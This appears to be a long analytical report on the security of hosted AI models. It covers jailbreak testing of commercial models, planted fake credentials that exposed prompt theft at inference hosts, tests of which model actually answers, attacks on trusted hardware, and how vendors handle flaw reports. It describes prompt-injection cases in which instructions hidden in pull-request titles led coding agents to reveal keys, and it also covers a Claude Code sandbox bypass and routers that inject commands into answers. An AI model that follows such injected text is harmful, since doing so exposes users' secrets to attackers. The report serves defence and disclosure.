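FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their defences. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied publicly that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, since some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards.

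Shah's point about severity has some merit. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether their instructions would work, and jailbreaking can make a model less accurate. Two outside experts rated the danger of each of the 180 most technical requests, and they agreed less on those about chemistry and explosives. But all four models received the same requests, so doubts about severity don't explain why 249 jailbreaks worked on Gemini and none worked on two of its competitors.

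A vendor can also object that a test leaves out some of its protection. FAR.AI's test included the filters on each API, but it measured only whether a harmful answer came back, not whether the company would later have noticed the traffic and closed the account. This omission matters most when an attacker needs many attempts. With Grok, about one random jailbreak in 16 was universal, so an attacker might find a working one before anybody reviewed the logs.

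Fable 5's extra layers may have improved its score. Some of the refusals FAR.AI recorded may have come from the weaker model that handles Fable 5's riskier queries, so the result might not hold on a route without that arrangement.

Companies sometimes fix flaws that outsiders find. FAR.AI says its test of GPT-5 and a separate test of how readily models try to persuade people of harmful things led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience, however, companies listen to such reports but dispute how serious the flaws are, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

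Improvements can also be limited to one subject. Ten of the expert-designed jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none of the ten was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

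## Checking from outside where prompts go and which model answers

Attack tests don't show who else reads a prompt on its way to the model, or whether the model that answers is the one the customer pays for. In November 2026 HD Moore, head of research at the industrial security company Dragos, published a check of where prompts go. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team put bait into two million prompts, and that the bait exposed intruders at three hosting companies and showed that some companies ignored zero data retention settings.

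### Two million planted secrets

Between July and November, Moore's team sent the prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own web link and fake credentials, such as a key to an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and logged every use. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from there. Moore could then look up the model, route and privacy setting used for that prompt. People do the same when they give every shop a different e-mail address to find out which one sells its customer list.

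The team also mapped the routes by including the address of an image on a Dragos server in each request. Any machine that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. Slightly faulty requests made each router wrap the error message it received from the next one, which exposed the chain of routers. Moore traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system the team couldn't identify. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

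### Intruders at three hosts

The earliest of the three break-ins began in mid-July, and none of the hosts knew about the intruders until Moore told them. In the largest, an intruder took every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The intruder tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep access. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one key planted on 21 October was first used the next day and was still in use three weeks later.

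Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers that the intruder was copying traffic as it entered the host's systems. If so, as KBY Technologies points out, a retention setting couldn't have protected those requests, because they were copied before it took effect. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

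The same intruder seems to have been inside two of the hosts, since someone used secrets from both at almost the same time from a single rented server. Dragos also considers it almost certain that the intruders copied real customers' requests. This inference is strong because an intruder who takes all the traffic can't tell bait from real requests without reading it.

### Leaks without a break-in

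Some sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered the lowest price, then logged and read the requests they received. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. Customers could reach such a seller without choosing the marketplace, because a separate router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

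Moore also found that a Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a large reseller that routes requests to many hosts, identified the models as MiniMax's. The visits usually came two or three days after the request. Visits also followed prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models, so a customer who chose an American host to keep data in the United States could still have had it sent to China.

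In one case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so Moore concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A stored list of links would explain the post equally well, but in either case someone had kept part of the prompt.

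### What the companies did

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero data retention status from 125 endpoints. The researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from the others as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all customers who might be affected. It is also adapting Moore's method for regular use, checking for hosts that forward requests to third parties, and requiring validation before it restores an endpoint's status.

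OpenRouter already let customers restrict their requests to endpoints with zero data retention. Until 22 November, a prompt sent with that setting on could have gone to any of the 125, so the setting was only as reliable as OpenRouter's information about each host.

The companies' explanations differ considerably. The table combines Cornelißen's account in *Dragos* (2026) with what *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports about MiniMax's notice.

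| Company | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI (host) | An AI coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of prompt samples | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala (host) | An intruder took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
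| Novita (host) | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself | No period given |
| MiniMax (developer) | A security monitor copied links from forwarded requests into its logs and opened some of them | Included requests marked for zero data retention |

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes the affected requests as a subset of those sent to its shared service. The company had collected the downloaded samples for routine software testing. They included five of the researchers' fake credentials, according to Faisal (2026) in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, which suggests Together AI was one of Moore's three hosts. Prompts can therefore leak from collected samples without anyone watching live traffic. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts.

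MiniMax has deleted the links from its security logs and switched off the monitor on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. It says it found no sign that prompts or answers reached third parties, apart from the links being opened. Outsiders can't check this because the evidence is in MiniMax's logs.

Neither Moore nor OpenRouter has said whether the three hosts with intruders are the three that OpenRouter removed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) says the removed hosts were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, citing a post on X. Removal doesn't show that a host was broken into, because OpenRouter was also acting on evidence that some hosts weren't following their own data policies.

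### What planted secrets miss

A planted secret reveals that someone has read it only if that person uses it. The test would miss an intruder who wanted business plans or who recognised the bait. A host that set off no alarm may therefore still have leaked, and the 3/*n* rule can't bound the risk because no one knows what share of thieves try the credentials they find.

A login with a bait AWS key is clearer evidence than a visit to a bait link. No one has an innocent reason to log in with a stranger's key, but software may open a link to check it for malware or to fetch a page the user asked about. One large American company received a link through its search service, which can open links as part of its normal operation. The company was still visiting that link more than two months later, which is harder to explain.

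The prompts weren't a random sample of ordinary traffic either, so the results don't show how likely it is that a particular customer's prompt leaked. Without the hosts' names, most customers can't learn whether they were affected unless OpenRouter or the host notifies them.

An earlier experiment with planted secrets supports the finding about resellers. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* reports that researchers found 28 malicious routers, 17 of which accessed the planted AWS secrets. Nine inserted malicious commands into the answers sent to customers, which could be worse than reading a prompt if the customer's software runs commands automatically.

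Customers can use the method too, as Dragos recommends. Every week, the insurer could put a unique AWS key into a made-up repair invoice, send it through its normal route and treat any use of the key as a leak. This would cost very little and would test the route the insurer actually uses, with its own privacy settings.

### Testing which model answers

Researchers check which model is answering by comparing many answers from the API with answers from a copy of the genuine model. Planted secrets can't identify the model, and asking it is unreliable because a reseller can add a hidden instruction telling the model what to call itself.

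Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Language models usually give varied answers to the same prompt, so the test compares the whole spread of answers using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x*′) + E *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2E *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the API, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the genuine model, *k* measures the similarity of two texts, and E is the average over many such pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, API answers are on average as similar to genuine answers as to each other, so the result is zero. The result grows as the models differ more.

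Suppose both models output only "covered" or "not covered", and *k* is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The API's model outputs "covered" 90% of the time and the genuine model 60%. Two API answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), two genuine answers match 52% of the time, and an API answer matches a genuine one 58% of the time. MMD² is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

For real answers, Gao and colleagues used a simple similarity measure, *k*, that counts the positions at which two texts agree. Small samples from identical models rarely show a difference of exactly zero, so the test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case.

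A study in summer 2024 tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. If each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone would produce one or two alarms, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. They don't prove fraud, since the host may have lowered the model's precision, trained it further or added a watermark. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may also serve altered models, because the test misses some.

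The test needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download Llama for this, but not GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. For those models, the insurer would have to compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API, and trust the developer to run the genuine model there.

A dishonest host can also make substitution much harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it is hard to detect, from answers alone, slightly altered models or hosts that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If the host swaps the model for one request in ten, the difference between the two sets of answers falls to a tenth and MMD² to a hundredth, from 0.18 to 0.0018 in the example above. The tester then needs roughly 100 times as many answers. A host that recognises the test prompts can send all of them to the genuine model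 and pass.

Cruder substitution still seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined resellers that claim to offer leading models but aren't authorised by the developers. The resold models failed about 46% of its identity tests, and their safety behaviour was unpredictable. Customers of those resellers would learn very little from a jailbreak figure published for the genuine model.

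### Tested in March, changed by June

Even honest vendors change their services. For *How Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) sent the same data to commercial recognition services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in 2020 and again in 2021. They found significant changes in 12 of 36 cases, including several in which the service had become less accurate.

The follow-up, *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), is a public collection of about 1.76 million answers that such services gave between 2020 and 2022, including labels for pictures. It shows that a service's overall accuracy can stay the same while the service gets better on some kinds of input and worse on others. A damage-scoring service could therefore keep its advertised accuracy but become worse at judging, say, dark cars. The insurer wouldn't notice unless it kept its old test photographs and sent them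 again.

A model's resistance to attack also changes over time, so a customer's test results can be out of date within months. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tried one well-known jailbreak on the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions it was supposed to refuse in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 fell only from 100% to 96%. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered fewer of the questions in June than in March, but GPT-3.5 answered more, rising from 2% to 8%.

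Customers could keep the March version for a while by using its dated name. Even then, the vendor could adjust a classifier's threshold or rewrite a hidden instruction, and a reseller could switch to a host with fewer safeguards.

Model-identity tests would miss many of these changes. They mostly use harmless prompts, which a jailbreak classifier lets through, so the answers look the same whether the classifier is on or off. To check the classifier, the insurer has to repeat its attack tests. If the service blocked 95 of 100 fixed attacks in March and 85 in June, chance would rarely produce such a large drop, but it could easily produce a drop to 93. An improvement may mean only that the vendor has learned to block those 100 attacks.

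### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on proof from the hardware instead of tests. The model runs in a protected part of the machine called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep out even the company operating the machine. The chip signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the code inside. The customer's software compares that fingerprint with the fingerprint of published code and, if they match, sends an encrypted prompt that only the protected code can read. Miller describes public logs that keep old certificates, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

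Customers could answer several of the questions above if this were used fully. If the published code never stores prompts, the certificate is evidence that the host keeps its retention promise. If the fingerprint also covers the model's weights and the safety classifier, the customer can see whether either has changed since March. The vendor wouldn't have to publish the weights, because a fingerprint shows a change without revealing the contents. But the certificate doesn't show how many jailbreaks the classifier stops.

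Few customers have this protection today. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell it as their distinguishing feature, but Miller estimates that such hosts handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Meta uses it for AI features in WhatsApp. Anthropic and OpenAI have published papers on the idea, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing the approach.

Phala's break-in shows that a TEE helps only if it is switched on. The server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the intruder had got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE would have stopped the theft.

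An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran NEAR AI's models inside the protected environment, and could have read requests on one server on 8 November, including confidential ones. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the technology "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". According to Miller, NEAR AI had never set the password that should have guarded the program's controls, and a second flaw, in its own software, let an outside request reach them. A correct certificate would have accurately identified this code even though it contained the flaws.

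The fingerprint may also leave out something important. Before WhatsApp's service launched, the security firm Trail of Bits examined it and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one problem in which the system loaded its settings after taking the fingerprint. A dishonest employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and the certificate would still have looked valid. In another, the certificate didn't prove that it was recent, so someone who had broken into one protected machine could have reused its certificate on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unresolved.

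A genuine certificate doesn't guarantee that the prompt goes to the machine that produced the certificate. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a certificate to a connection. None prevented an attack in which the customer's software checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one.

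Someone who controls the hardware can attack the chip's secrets directly. In 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys from older Intel machines. This let them forge certificates, and Phala stopped using that technology. Another attack that year, TEE.fail, defeated the newest protections from all three major chipmakers with a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that such attacks need physical access but points out that the technology is supposed to guard against this threat.

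The attacks have continued in 2026. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) described one that feeds a protected machine old encrypted data. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two on AMD's version, one of which can also forge certificates. An insurer that trusts its host and worries about outside hackers can probably accept this risk, but an insurer that wants protection from the host itself has less reason to rely on the certificate.

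Publishing the code lets outsiders check it for flaws, which they can't do with an ordinary API, but they don't always find the flaws in time. The app company teemoon had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July and noted in August that SGLang's controls had no password, but it missed the two flaws that the intruder combined in November. At Venice, four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's, missed a weakness that could have let an insider read the answers. Another researcher, known as KTibow, found it.

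## How vendors accept reports of flaws

An outsider who finds a flaw in a service, whether by reading its published code or by attacking its API, has to tell someone who can fix it. The software industry has a routine for this called coordinated disclosure, which has five steps:

1. Report: the finder tells the vendor privately and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. Embargo: the finder keeps the flaw secret for a limited time, often 90 days.
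3. Fix: the vendor releases a corrected version.
4. Identifier: the flaw gets a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) in a public catalogue, so that scanning software can look for it.
5. Advisory: the vendor publishes a notice that lists the affected versions and tells customers what to do.

The embargo protects customers while the vendor works on a fix, and its deadline stops the vendor from keeping the flaw secret forever. If the vendor doesn't respond, or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can turn to a coordinator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has received reports, arranged fixes among the affected vendors and helped publish advisories since 1988.

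Anthropic is shortening its embargoes on flaws that it finds in other companies' software. For reports made from January 2027, software makers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, down from 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic reasons that if one AI model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too, so the flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months.

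Even for ordinary software, the process of reporting and fixing flaws often stalls. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629. Some maintainers had released a fix without publishing an advisory.

The usual routine for handling software flaws fits hosted AI models less well. The vendor can change the model or its classifiers for everyone at once, so customers have nothing to install and less use for an identifier for the flaw. A fix may only make an attack less likely to work. Many reports are also turned away at the start because the vendor doesn't accept reports about how its model behaves.

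### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policies and classified their contents. To check this classification for the passages about AI, two researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

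One study found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors it examined. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% offered little more than an e-mail address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel. Customers of large developers are therefore better served than the averages suggest.

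The table shows how often the policies that mention a type of flaw accept or exclude it.

| Type of flaw | Mentions that accept it | Mentions that exclude it | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
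| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from very few policies. Most of the 264 vendors mention neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks, and at most ten (about 4%) expressly accept reports of prompt injection. No more than four would have expressly accepted a report that retouching photographs in a certain way reliably raised a service's damage scores.

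Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because their policies address AI flaws and offer some way to report them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, describe in some detail the reports they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or attacks to an existing list. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, send people who report AI problems to a separate address and pay nothing for these reports.

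The largest group, with 115 vendors, has a reporting channel but doesn't mention AI in its own policies. These vendors may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code, although its policy didn't mention AI. But a researcher can't tell in advance whether such a vendor will accept a report.

The remaining 103 vendors are classed as "restrictive", but most are probably less hostile than that term implies. Only seven expressly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all, and Piao and colleagues suggest that many are young companies that haven't set one up yet.

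The policies date from 2025 or earlier, and some have changed. For example, OpenAI has since opened a public safety bounty, and it accepts prompt injections that reliably hijack a user's agent. A written policy also doesn't show how a vendor handles the reports it receives, since one vendor may fix a flaw in a week while another with an identical policy takes a year.

### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

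In their policies, vendors give several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors exclude flaws without a demonstrable impact, and seven exclude behaviour that they consider normal for a language model. Five exclude flaws that can't be reproduced reliably, four consider the risk low, and two argue that they can't patch the flaw.

Google's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing every jailbreak may be impossible.

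The first reason comes from conventional security, where a flaw usually matters because it lets one person reach another's data or account. Someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing harms nobody else. A prompt injection affects someone else's session, which probably explains why vendors accept reports of it more often. But the argument doesn't work for answers that can do harm outside the session, such as working attack code, or when users can harm a vendor's business customers from their own sessions. For example, an insurer loses money if a claimant talks its assistant into approving a payment.

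OpenAI made an argument similar to Google's second reason, writing that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has also said fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides can be right, since a vendor may be able to block a reported jailbreak within days and still need years to make its model resistant to new ones. A reporting channel is useful as long as the vendor can block reported jailbreaks quickly.

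The problem of reproducing a flaw seems easier to solve. One screenshot proves little when a model's answers vary, but a researcher can report that an attack worked in 30 out of 100 attempts, and the vendor can run it another 100 times.

Vendors also have to deal with the volume of reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, split its bounty into a public and a private one after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports that turn out to be false or theoretical. A channel for jailbreaks would need similar rules because anyone with a chatbot can produce something that looks like a jailbreak, but the risk of false reports doesn't justify having no channel.

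For its newer safety bounty, OpenAI decides which flaws to accept largely by the harm they can cause. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the program excludes jailbreaks that merely produce rude language but may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and that OpenAI can fix. This seems better than excluding all jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak can do little harm in one product and much more in another.

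### One flaw, several recipients

A researcher may also not know where to report a flaw. If a hidden instruction in a repair invoice takes over an insurer's claims assistant, the cause could be the insurer's own software, a filter that the host never switched on, or the model itself. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on another developer's model forward reports to that developer or name the AI services they use, so that researchers can contact the right vendor themselves.

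Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found five problems:

- Many researchers don't know which channels exist or what happens after they submit a report. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
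- The systems accept different kinds of flaw and use different categories to describe them.
- One form has 53 fields and another has seven. Most ask for the model's name but have no separate field for its version or the route by which the researcher reached it, which developers need to know.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
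- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, chiefly sexual images of children. Someone testing an image generator could break the law by attaching the evidence.

If a report of a jailbreak doesn't say which company's API was used, the model's developer might test the jailbreak on its own API, find that it fails there because it works only through a reseller, and conclude that the report is wrong.

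Longpre and colleagues built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, to address these problems. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

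The form then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download this file without sending it to anyone. If the reporter wants to share it, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, including the model's developer, coordinators such as CERT/CC and incident databases. The system then sends the report to the recipients the reporter chooses, either directly or by e-mail. A researcher reporting the invoice attack could reach both the model's developer and CERT/CC with one submission, instead of having to find and complete two forms.

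Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it, but vendors don't have to act on the reports they receive. The form also doesn't file the incident reports that some laws require.

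### Secret programmes and open ones

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find a jailbreak have no good way to report it. They write that many vendors have no official channel for jailbreaks, and that most existing programmes require a non-disclosure agreement and grade reports by criteria that outsiders can't see. Both have reported jailbreaks to vendors, so they know the system well but also have an interest in changing it.

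One example of a missing channel is SpaceXAI, whose bounty excludes model problems and refers people to a safety e-mail address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automatic. The feedback buttons in Google's product offered no way to describe a method and produced no acknowledgement.

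One suggested reason that vendors leave some reports of flaws unanswered is fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence later. This is plausible, but vendors with too few staff to answer reports would also be silent, and one unanswered e-mail can't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks. In 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological topics from $25,000 to $50,000. Its top reward for an exceptional security finding is $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). To win the full reward in the GPT-5.5 round, a researcher had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* placed "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications"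 under an NDA.

Anthropic runs both a closed and an open programme, so the two can be compared within one company. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* for the closed programme and mainly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account for the open one.

| | Closed programme | Open programme |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Jailbreaks for hacking with Claude Fable 5 |
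| Who can submit | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| NDA | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Telling other vendors | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Criteria | An internal rubric | Anthropic has published a draft severity scale |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains the difference. Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the US government cut off access to Fable 5, when the company needed to show that it took such reports seriously. The danger of the subject could also explain part of the difference, because nobody can patch people against a pathogen the way a defender can patch software against a published hacking method.

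Some secrecy in the closed programme has a clear purpose. Anthropic gives participants its test questions and free access to a model with its latest classifiers, which would be hard if they could publish everything. Publishing harmful answers about biology would also be dangerous, even after Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

A permanent ban on discussing jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed is harder to justify. The main argument for it is that the same jailbreak might still work on another company's model, but then that company needs to know, and the NDA doesn't clearly let the researcher tell them. Customers also lose information, because a participant who disagrees with a vendor's announcement that testers found no universal jailbreak may not be allowed to explain why.

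When Anthropic finds a flaw in another company's software, it normally plans to publish after 30 or 45 days, with more time for unusually difficult fixes. But when outsiders find a security flaw in Anthropic's own systems, its public bounty policy supports their right to publish but asks them to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation, which has no deadline. Researchers can't easily avoid this wait by going through the bounty platform, HackerOne, because its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* require them to follow each programme's own policy.

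Google restricts publication less than Anthropic does. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, it asks finders for time to fix a flaw before they publish it, but adds that "we buy bugs, not silence". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Google's programme covered prompt attacks, adversarial changes to inputs and model theft, but not jailbreaks. A researcher who found a jailbreak in mid-2025 could therefore earn a reward from Anthropic, on condition of confidentiality, but not from Google.

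Anthropic's public bounty policy gives an e-mail address for jailbreaks, and in early 2026 its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also offered a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak. But neither page explains how Anthropic grades such a report or when the sender may publish it, so their criticism still holds for what happens after a report is sent.

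### Paid reports without an advisory

Vendors sometimes pay for a report without telling customers about the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection against three coding agents that work on GitHub. Guan put instructions into text that the agents read, such as the title of a proposed change to a program. The agents followed the instructions and revealed passwords and access keys.

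Anthropic paid $100 in November 2025 and rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. GitHub first replied that it knew of the issue and couldn't reproduce it, but later paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three issued a CVE number or an advisory, although Anthropic added a warning to its documentation.

Anthropic's payment looks small for a critical flaw, but its bounty policy of May 2026 may explain the amount. The policy offers $100 for reports that lead Anthropic to document a risk. If the same rule applied in 2025, Anthropic was treating the attack largely as a risk for customers to manage. That view is defensible because no vendor can fully prevent prompt injection, but customers have to know about a risk to manage it.

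The argument that customers have nothing to install doesn't apply here either, because these agents are tools that customers add to their own projects. Some customers stay on an old version for months. Their scanning software would have flagged that version if the flaw had received a CVE number, whereas a paragraph in the documentation reaches only those who happen to reread it.

In another dispute, Guan complained that Anthropic had quietly fixed a flaw in its coding agent, Claude Code. The flaw let an attacker get around the limits on which websites the agent could contact. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic replied that its own staff had found the flaw first and released the fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report. Anthropic therefore marked the report as a duplicate.

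The dates support Anthropic's account of who found the flaw first. They have no bearing on Guan's other complaint, that Anthropic had issued no CVE number and left the flaw out of its release notes. Customers had used the affected feature for more than five months. Regardless of who found the flaw, they needed to know about that period so they could check their logs and replace any stolen keys.

A related flaw in the same feature did get a CVE number, though Guan objected that the CVE named a software component few Claude Code users had heard of. Customers can also learn about a flaw from another company. Microsoft, for example, published its discovery that one of Anthropic's coding tools could expose secrets from customers' automated workflows.

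A useful advisory for a flaw in a hosted model would tell an insurer which model versions and routes the flaw affected, when it began and ended, and whether the vendor's logs show that anyone exploited it. The vendor could disclose all of this without publishing the prompt that triggers the flaw.

### Embargoes that end

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose replacing permanent confidentiality with a limited embargo. The NDA would still cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but the researcher could describe the finding in general terms once the vendor had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable time had passed. The researcher could also tell governments and other affected vendors at any time.

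Disclosure is difficult when a jailbreak still works at the end of the embargo. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software may publish it anyway, partly to pressure the vendor. But if a jailbreak gives useful answers about weapons, publishing the method could do more harm than the delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave largely solve this by separating a general description from the full prompt. The public can then learn that a vendor has left a serious flaw open for three months, but not how to exploit it.

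Researchers can already give developers advance notice of flaws without signing an NDA. Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, promises to do this for severe flaws, including universal jailbreaks, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The policy treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately, so it doesn't embargo every finding that a chatbot is biased or unreliable. Such findings are usually safe to publish.

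### Published criteria

A vendor that grades reports about its own product has an incentive to give low grades, since they save it money and embarrassment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent specialist. Management could overrule the specialist, but would have to include the case in published statistics.

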